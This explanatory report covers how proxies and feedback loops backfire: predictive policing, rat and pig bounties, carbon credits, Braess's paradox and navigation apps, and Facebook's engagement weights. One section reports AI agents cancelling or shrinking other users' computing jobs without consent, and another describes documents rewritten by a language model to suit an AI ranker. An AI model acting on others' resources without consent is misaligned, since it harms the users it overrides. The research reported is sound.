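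The police can filter the data in this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor of such systems, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The patrol shares varied wildly between runs without the filter, but stayed around the correct share when it was applied, though with a lot of noise. The method assumes that an officer's chance of discovering crime reflects the true crime rate. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, discarding records in proportion to patrols will leave that bias in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their solution might fail if this assumption doesn't hold.

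### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland estimates came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records with a separate estimate of drug use. They made that estimate by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

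Lum and Isaac then gave the police's drug records to PredPol's algorithm and noted which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This first result involved no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in the records.

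To study feedback, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which conducted the study, points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates being right. It does depend on the assumed 20% increase. The Markup (2021) noted that the study used no predictions from a system in use, and that few independent reviews exist because companies haven't released their raw data.

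*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar drift in a simulation of Baltimore, where patrols were spread less evenly between neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

### Patrols and arrests in Los Angeles

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of algorithm on real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately marked 150-by-150-metre boxes on a map where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. A random draw decided which map the officers received. The two kinds of map looked the same, and the officers didn't know there was a difference. The trial covered 510 test days across the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

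The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside its boxes on days when officers weren't using them, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes. When officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes, the figure dropped to 3.9%. A self-defeating forecast would produce such a drop, but this one is small enough to be due to chance.

Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrolling the algorithm's boxes at average levels reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The reduction with the analyst's maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

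The 7.4% comes from comparing days with more patrolling to days with less, and nobody had randomised the amount of patrolling. Officers visited the boxes when other calls left them free, so days with more crime could also have had less patrolling, which would make the patrols seem more effective than they were. The trial did randomise the maps, and total crime barely differed between them. The Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. Southwest had more crimes with the algorithm, 981 against 936, though these counts leave out some shifts.

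In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied arrests from the same trial. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's, but they made no more arrests across the divisions as a whole on algorithm days than on analyst days. The racial mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. More crime happened in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill.

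The doubling of arrests is evidence for half of the feedback loop, since sending officers to a place produced more police records there. Those arrests didn't feed back into the algorithm, because it learned from crime reports, which came mostly from the public. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same places 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's, but feedback and lasting concentrations of crime would explain that equally well.

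Brantingham and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for a system that learns from arrests or focuses on offences where police have more discretion, as in the Oakland simulation. Their data also excluded stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest, and couldn't show whether the police were already biased on both kinds of day.

Other trials have found little effect on crime. The R Street Institute concluded in *What Works in American Policing* (July 2026) that more rigorous tests had produced more modest findings. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* randomly assigned 20 police districts to normal policing or to one of three responses to the forecasts, and the differences in crime were not statistically significant. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies'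 *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) was still calling for randomised trials.

### The Chicago list

Chicago's police used predictions about people instead of places. In March 2013 they put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List meant to reduce gun violence. The software gave higher scores to people if anyone they had been arrested with, or anyone arrested with those associates, had later become a homicide victim.

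Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list's first year. Because people were not randomly assigned to the list, they drew a comparison group from 17,754 other people with at least one such link and weighted it to resemble the listed people in age, criminal record and other characteristics. People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Homicides in the city were already falling, and the list made no detectable difference to the trend.

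However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have backfired by leading to more shootings, or police may have used it to look for suspects after shootings. There were only 9 arrests among the listed people and 5 in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues tried to check whether the shootings happened before or after the list came out, but they had dates for only five of the nine. Four of those five came afterwards, a similar proportion to that among the 17,754 others. They thought the second explanation was more likely, partly because Chicago police told them that officers used the list this way, but they couldn't rule out a backfire.

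The list was also a weak test of prevention, since commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with it. The main change was that listed people had more recorded contact with the police. In principle, this could create a feedback loop, because new arrests can add new links between people and raise their scores. The evaluation covered only the first version of the list, so it could not detect one.

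### Distorted patrols and the amount of crime

A feedback loop can distort crime records and patrols without changing the amount of crime. It can also increase crime by drawing patrols away from some places. Suppose two districts would each have 100 crimes a year without patrols. Half of the police force prevents 20 crimes in a district, and the whole force prevents 30, because each extra officer in the same place deters less than the one before. An even split leaves 160 crimes in total. If a feedback loop sends the whole force to one district, the total rises to 170. The system has backfired compared with the even split, although crime is still below the 200 there would be without patrols.

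If the second half of the force prevented as many crimes as the first, sending everyone to one district would still leave 160 crimes. The loop would not increase crime, but one district would receive all the protection and all the unwanted police attention. The loop's effect on total crime therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra patrols declines as more are added, which none of these studies measured.

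| Study | Records | Patrols or police contact | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Fixed by assumption |
| Lum and Isaac | Real police records, with simulated additions | Simulated | Estimated from a survey and held fixed |
| Mohler and colleagues | Real crime reports | Measured as minutes in boxes | Measured through crime reports |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Real arrests | From the same trial | Used to calculate arrests per crime |
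| Saunders and colleagues | Real arrests and contacts | Measured as recorded contacts | Measured through homicides and shooting victims |

The simulations show how a loop could distort records and patrols, but they could not have found an increase in crime because they held the crime rate fixed. The field studies could have detected an increase, but none established one. However, they did not follow a system that repeatedly retrained on arrests it had led to, which is the case where the simulations predict the strongest loop. A trial of such a system would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey of victims.

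## What happens when the people affected respond to the system?

In the policing simulations the crime rate was fixed, so nobody could react to a patrol, but real people do. Some start producing whatever the system rewards. Others take the best option the system offers them, and the overall result gets worse because everyone else does the same.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902 the French administrators of Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China. Researchers had recently linked the disease to rat fleas. Brown rats had settled in the new sewers under the French Quarter, and residents reported them climbing out of toilets. *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (Vann, 2003) reconstructs the campaign that followed.

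Vann came across the Hanoi rat hunt by chance in a French colonial archive. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that one file held about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed each day in two districts between April and July. The first forms recorded a few hundred a day, but daily totals of 7,000 to 14,000 soon became common. Vann said on the radio programme Freakonomics that the count was 7,442 on 19 May and peaked at 20,114 on 12 June. The numbers then fell to a few dozen, and the last form recorded none.

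Hanoi paid a few cents for each rat's tail. After about three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. A health official found one of the farms in a village just outside the city.

This is much better evidence of breeding than anyone has found for the cobras of Delhi. But nobody counted the living rats, so it is unclear whether Hanoi ended up with more of them than it would have had without the bounty. The drop in the daily totals doesn't settle this, since rats may have become scarce or people may have stopped hunting them. It is also unclear how many of the kills the bounty paid for. In the radio account, hired exterminators made the June kills before the city offered a bounty, while Franceschini dates the bounty to April.

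### When does a bounty increase the problem?

A bounty gives people a reason to add to the problem if the reward for each unit exceeds the cost of producing it and the payer can't tell newly produced units from existing ones. A bounty on rat tails can meet both conditions, because rats are cheap to breed and a farmed rat's tail looks like a wild rat's. If the bounty reduces the number of wild rats at first, breeding can become more attractive, because the remaining wild rats take longer to catch while the cost of raising a rat stays the same.

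Whether the bounty backfires depends on what breeders do with their rats. Suppose a city would have 10,000 rats without a bounty. Hunters kill 4,000 of them, breeders raise another 6,000, and the city pays for 10,000 tails. If the breeders kill their rats, 6,000 remain, which is an improvement, though the city has overpaid for it. If the breeders cut off the tails and release the rats, the city has 12,000, which is more than it would have had without the bounty. Paying for whole bodies would prevent this, at least until the city cancelled the bounty, when breeders might release the rats they no longer had a reason to keep.

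Unlike in Hanoi, there are population estimates for a bounty on wild pigs at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia. Freakonomics reported that from 2007 the base paid $40 for each tail. Rob Holtfreter, a researcher from Auburn University, estimated the starting population at about 1,000 pigs. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than a thousand, but Holtfreter's tracking and trapping data showed that the population had doubled.

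Some of the tails probably came from pigs outside the base. Local meat processors described callers asking for spare tails, and a piglet cost only $5 or $10. Those tails wasted the Army's money but didn't add any pigs to the base. The bait was more harmful, because the base let hunters fill buckets with leftover steaks and dinner rolls from its cafeterias, and the pigs they didn't shoot ate well and bred. A drought was also ending, so there was more wild food. The population rose during the bounty, but without an estimate of how much it would have risen anyway, nobody can say how much of the increase the programme caused.

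### Waste gas and carbon credits

Some Russian chemical plants had a similar opportunity and left better records. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emissions limits for developed countries. Under its Joint Implementation scheme, a project in one of these countries could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the atmosphere. A buyer in another country could then use the credit to emit one more tonne.

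The plants produced two very powerful greenhouse gases as waste: HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which the electrical industry also uses. Destroying a tonne of either could earn thousands of credits. *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the waste, and sometimes more than the cost of making the main product. Gas that a plant made for the credits was chemically identical to gas it would have made anyway, so both conditions for increasing the problem held.

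In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of the plants' waste. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, one plant in Perm produced waste SF6 equal to 2% of its useful SF6 before it could earn credits, and 16.9% afterwards. Its production of useful gas had not risen to match. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) gives the plants' total as 54 million, so more than half were excess.

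The timing is the best evidence that credits caused the increase. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers couldn't prove fraud, but whether the scheme backfired doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had earlier found a similar pattern in the Clean Development Mechanism, a sister scheme in developing countries, where plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't claim credits.

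The harm came from the credits, not the extra gas, which the plants destroyed before it could warm the climate. Suppose a plant would normally release 2 tonnes of waste gas a year, each equivalent to 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it destroys the gas and sells 20,000 credits, the plant emits 20,000 tonnes less and buyers emit 20,000 tonnes more. Total emissions stay the same, and the only gain is a cheaper reduction. If the plant instead makes 17 tonnes of waste gas and destroys it all, it sells 170,000 credits, which let buyers emit 170,000 tonnes more. Its own emissions still fall by only 20,000 tonnes, so total emissions rise by 150,000 tonnes.

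A credit of this kind therefore leaves total emissions unchanged at best, and any overcounting raises them above what they would have been without the trade. In principle, the selling country would have to make up the difference to stay within its own limit, but Russia was already well below its limit because its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimated that the whole scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. The waste-gas plants account for only a small part of this. Many other credits probably went to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, almost two-thirds of the scheme's credits ended up in the European Union's emissions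 trading system, where they may have undone some 400 million tonnes of cuts. The estimate assumes that buyers would otherwise have made the cuts themselves. If governments would have agreed to weaker limits without access to cheap credits, the true figure is lower.

The quality of the credits varied greatly between countries. Yeo reports that 97% of the credits issued in Germany were sound, compared with 70% in Poland, while over 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine raised significant concerns. Those two countries had issued about 90% of all credits. A host country could approve its own projects, and 97% of credits had no international oversight. An official of the scheme's supervisory committee called for international oversight of every project.

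The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its trading system in 2013. The price of a Joint Implementation credit also fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by 2015, so plants had much less to gain from making extra waste. In 2016, countries agreed the Kigali Amendment to another treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The amendment requires its members to destroy HFC-23 from refrigerant plants as far as practicable, and a plant that must do this at its own expense has no reason to make more.

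### Documents rewritten for a ranker

The plants exploited a payment for each unit. Where a system ranks people's work instead, they can change the work to suit the ranking, as publishers did after Facebook changed its feed in 2018. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when a whole population of documents does this repeatedly. They took 20 queries in each of six areas, including shopping, news and debate, with five to ten documents for each query. They then ran 20 rounds of the following steps:

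1. A language model ranks the documents for each query. It does this five times with the documents in different orders, and the simulation averages the results.
2. A simple statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations. It picks the five features that best distinguish the winners.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring them closer to the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts.

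A third model, from a different company, scored each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. Gao, Su and colleagues then measured the correlation between these scores and the documents' similarity to that round's winners. A correlation of 1 would mean that the documents most similar to the winners always scored highest, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Area | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Mean quality at start | Mean quality after 20 rounds |
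|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six areas. If the ranker was meant to help people find good documents, the winning features became a worse guide for that purpose. But average quality hardly changed, rising in retail and falling most in books, by 0.18 points. The documents didn't become much more alike either, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenisation.

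To check whether rewriting alone could explain the drop in correlation, the researchers ran the simulation in three areas with documents copying randomly chosen targets instead of the winners. The correlation barely changed in retail and rose slightly in debate. In news it fell by 0.036, about a third of the drop when documents copied the winners. Copying the winners therefore seems to matter, though it may not explain the whole drop.

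The correlations were weak from the start, so there was little relationship to lose. They also changed unevenly, and in news the correlation was higher after 15 rounds than at the beginning. The winning features changed from round to round, so the first and last figures don't describe the same set of features. The ranker never changed, whereas a real search company could respond to the rewriting. Real writers would also know much less about what the ranker rewards. The quality scores stand in for human judgement but correlated with it only moderately (0.58 in a check of 60 documents).

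### A free road that lengthens every journey

Rules meant to reduce traffic can provoke workarounds too. Mexico City barred each car from the road on certain days, depending on its number plate. Freakonomics reports that many people bought a second car, often an older one, and that total driving went up. Traffic can also get worse even when nobody is evading a rule or exploiting a reward.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can lengthen everyone's journey, even if the number of drivers stays the same. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, passing through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers using it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes.

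With no other roads, the drivers split evenly between the routes, because if more drivers chose one route, it would become slower and some would switch back. Each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so every journey takes 65 minutes.

The city now opens a free link from A to B that takes no time at all:

1. Drivers can now reach B by going through A. Even if all 4,000 use the narrow road to A, this takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the wide road. Everyone therefore goes to A.
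2. From A, drivers can take the link to B and then the narrow road to End. This also takes at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the wide road from A. Everyone therefore takes the link.
3. Both narrow roads now carry all 4,000 drivers, so the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

No driver can save time by switching routes alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the link, their journeys would take 65 minutes again, but the first to break the agreement would get there in 40. If the city built the link to shorten journeys, it has instead added 15 minutes to each one.

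The link's effect depends on how many people are driving. With fewer than 3,000 drivers, it shortens every journey; with 1,000, for example, it would cut the journey from 50 minutes to 20. With between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, it lengthens every journey. Above 9,000, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link. A planner who tested it only in light traffic might not discover that it makes journeys longer when more people drive.

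### Navigation apps

A navigation app can have the same effect as a new road by telling drivers about a route they didn't know. Suppose the link between A and B has always existed, but only drivers with the app know about it. The other drivers still split evenly between the two old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Their journey (minutes) | Everyone else's journey | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
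| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The app does the most good overall when one driver in eight has it, although even then it slows down everyone else. The overall benefit is gone by the time a quarter of drivers have it. Once more than 2,500 drivers have it, even those with the app take longer than before it existed. But at every stage, drivers with the app arrive sooner than those without it. A company that compared only the two groups would report that its app saves time, and each customer would be right to keep using it.

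Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that, in a class of simple road networks, drivers who learn about extra routes can never end up worse off as a result. They also proved that in any other network, learning about extra routes leaves those drivers worse off under some combination of travel times. The theorem doesn't show how often real roads have such travel times.

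*Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2008) modelled the main roads of Boston, London and New York. In the model, when drivers each chose their own fastest route, journeys could take up to 30% longer than with the best coordinated plan, and closing certain streets reduced delays. This suggests that Braess's paradox could occur in real cities. However, the study compared selfish drivers with perfectly coordinated ones, so it did not test how navigation apps affect delays.

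Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications*, modelled the spread of routing apps on the Los Angeles road network. In the model, drivers without an app had limited knowledge of the smaller roads. As more drivers used apps, average journey times and the total distance driven fell across the region, but traffic increased on local streets in the towns beside the highways, as drivers left the highway to avoid jams. As with the two wings of the care home, whether the system made the problem worse depends on the area it was meant to cover.

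*Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (Arora and colleagues, 2021), by researchers mostly at Google, also reported a benefit. It combined traffic data from Salt Lake City with a detailed simulation. It estimated that the app's users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions, and that users to whom the app suggested a different route saved 12.5% of their travel time. The data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when there was less traffic than usual. The estimates cover only the app's users, and in the table above, users save time even at levels of use where the average driver loses it.

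Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities*, varied the share of drivers following a navigation app's advice. As more drivers followed it, traffic became concentrated on fewer roads. The apps could reduce emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or disappeared above a threshold that depended on the city and the app. This resembles the table's early rows, where the average journey first improves and then becomes no better than it was at the start.

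All four of these city studies rely on simulation, because a city can't easily stop every driver from using the apps for long enough to measure traffic without them. Together, the studies make it plausible that apps help while few people use them and help less as they spread. They don't establish that apps have made congestion worse in any real city.

### A separate AI agent for each user

People also increasingly share resources through AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking.

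The table gives results for two of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
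| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| Group order or booking | One user's particular request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

When the agents sharing a computing budget couldn't talk to one another, the results fell to 7% and 2%. In the clinic, however, Opus agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

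Unlike Braess's drivers, who each did the best they could for themselves, many agents in these teams served both the group and their own users badly. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents almost always sent their user's request to the agent that placed the order, but across four models, the request arrived before that agent committed in only 47% to 67% of cases.

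Some agents also helped the group at the expense of individual users. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

Paliskara and colleagues could often improve the results, but each setting needed a different remedy. For the computing budget, they added an agent to lead the team and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight with this leader beat the coordinator. For group orders, a leader made almost no difference, but blocking the checkout until the agent placing the order had read all its messages worked better. When they reran failed Opus orders, 73% honoured the request with this block, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the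 Opus team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3%, but it had not been given the new instructions.

Every experiment used a single agent serving everyone as its baseline. None included a group of people sharing the budget or the calendar without AI, so they don't show whether the agents left users worse off than they would have been without agents. The scenarios also guaranteed a conflict, since there was never enough of the resource for everyone. A group can waste a shared resource through underuse as well as competition. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that left capacity unused even though they all had evidence that it had increased.

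## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more of what they were meant to reduce?

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses.

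The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a way to improve well-being. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reports that he complained that watching videos and reading news on Facebook was too often passive. He expected people to spend less time on the platform, at least at first, and said the overhaul would also help address concerns about propaganda on social media. The target problem was therefore passive, unhealthy use of Facebook and, to some extent, propaganda. The proxy was a score for "meaningful social interactions".

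### Thirty points for a comment

Much of what outsiders know about this score comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reported that a like earned one point, a reaction (such as the angry or laughing face) or a reshare with no added text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* defines a significant comment as one with at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

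Staff had just over a month to choose the first set of weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting. Many users cared little about having their posts reshared, for example, but a reshare still counted as much as five likes.

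Facebook had a business reason to want more activity. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The change worked by this standard. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although Metz describes a 2019 internal note that listed time spent looking at News Feed as having increased.

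Users gained something too, since posts shared by close connections were, according to one memo, more trustworthy and more meaningful to them than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

### Anger and reshares

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, because it had lost traffic since the change, but that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also checked 13 other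 popular publishers and sites and saw the same problem.

Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties reported that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

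Other internal research found that reshares contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation, toxicity and violent content. The formula ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for those posts in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo about the meeting, would not launch the change if it greatly reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that score to represent what was good for users, but it had become a reason to reject a fix for harmful content.

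Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry reaction. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that company data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing this reaction were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight from 5 points to 1.5, and planned to cut it to zero from about October 2020. Once the weight was zero, the data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

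### What the leaked documents can establish

Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* of quoting selectively from leaked material, and argued that no single study of social media and well-being could be conclusive. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the newspaper that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company also told Metz that it had ranked posts by likes, comments and shares before 2018, and had tested several versions of the new score before launching it.

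The leaked documents are good evidence of what the weights were, why staff chose them and what worried staff afterwards, but weaker evidence of how the change affected the feed as a whole. Reporters could quote only from what Haugen had disclosed, and alarming memos were more newsworthy than reassuring ones. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the team may have found it easier to blame an algorithm than to take responsibility for a negative campaign.

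The findings on reshares and angry reactions are more useful because each concerns a change to one part of the formula. They indicate that these parts were adding bad content to the feed, but they do not establish that the 2018 feed contained more of it in total than the feed it replaced, which also ranked posts by engagement.

The evidence that the change lowered well-being instead of raising it is weaker still, because none of it compares the well-being of users with and without the change. The closest evidence is the survey in which many users thought their feeds had got worse, but people can dislike their feed without being unhappier.

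### Why an angry reply counts as interest

Social media companies may want satisfied users, repeat visits or advertising revenue, but they have no good way of tracing any of these back to a single post. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, engagement is attractive because every post a user sees produces an immediate result. A typical ranking system works roughly as follows:

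1. It gathers the posts that a user could see.
2. For each post, it uses past behaviour to predict the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by the weight of that action and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on it. With Facebook's 2018 weights, the photo's expected score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points. Another friend has written a post mocking the user's politics. The user has a 2% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of leaving an angry reaction and a 4% chance of writing a significant comment. Its expected score is 0.02 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.52 points, about three times the photo's.

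If a stranger had written the second post, the 0.3 multiplier would have reduced its score to 0.46, just below the photo's. The formula therefore gave users some protection from provocative posts by strangers, but not from those by friends.

The score doesn't depend on why the user replied, so a furious comment earns the same 30 points as a grateful one. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Bernstein points out that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as signs that they want more.

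Changing the measure used to rank a feed can remove one such problem and still allow another. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to predicted watch time. Videos that viewers abandon after a few seconds score low on watch time, but it doesn't measure whether viewers were glad to have watched.

### A loop between clicks and rankings

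Ranking posts by predicted engagement is also performative, because people are more likely to click on whatever is near the top. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model of the resulting feedback loop. It has ten news items about the same event, and each item and each user has a political stance between −2 (extreme left) and 2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time:

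1. The user clicks on one item. The chance of choosing a given item depends on its stance, the user's stance and its position in the list. Moving an item up one place multiplies its appeal by β.
2. The user may then highlight the item, which means liking or sharing it.
3. The item gains 1 point of popularity for the click alone, or 1 + η points if the user also highlighted it.
4. The next user sees the items in order of popularity.

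The parameter η is the reward for active engagement, and λ sets the degree of personalisation. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each have their own list. A click adds full points to the list for the user's own group and 1 − λ times as many to each of the other two, so everybody sees the same list when λ is 0, and each group's list depends only on what that group does when λ is 1.

D'Ignazi and colleagues showed randomly ordered lists to 432 Americans to estimate how people behave. They found a β of about 1.09, which makes the top item roughly twice as likely to attract a click as the tenth, other things being equal. Participants favoured items that matched their own stance. Participants at either extreme highlighted about half of the items they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

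That last difference matters when highlights earn a reward. With η at 100, someone who highlights half of the items they click on adds an average of 51 points per click, while someone who highlights 35% adds 36. People at the extremes therefore influence the ranking about 40% more per click, whereas with η at 0 every click counts the same.

In simulations, clicks became more extreme and more divided between left and right as either parameter rose, and personalisation had the larger effect. The researchers then tested two settings on 1,534 people. One had neither feature, and the other had full personalisation and a highlight reward of 100. The news items concerned gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Each setting ran three times per topic, with about 250 people contributing to each run. The table gives the average position of each kind of item, where 1 is the top of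 the list.

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Both features, left-wing users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Both features, centrist users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Both features, right-wing users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

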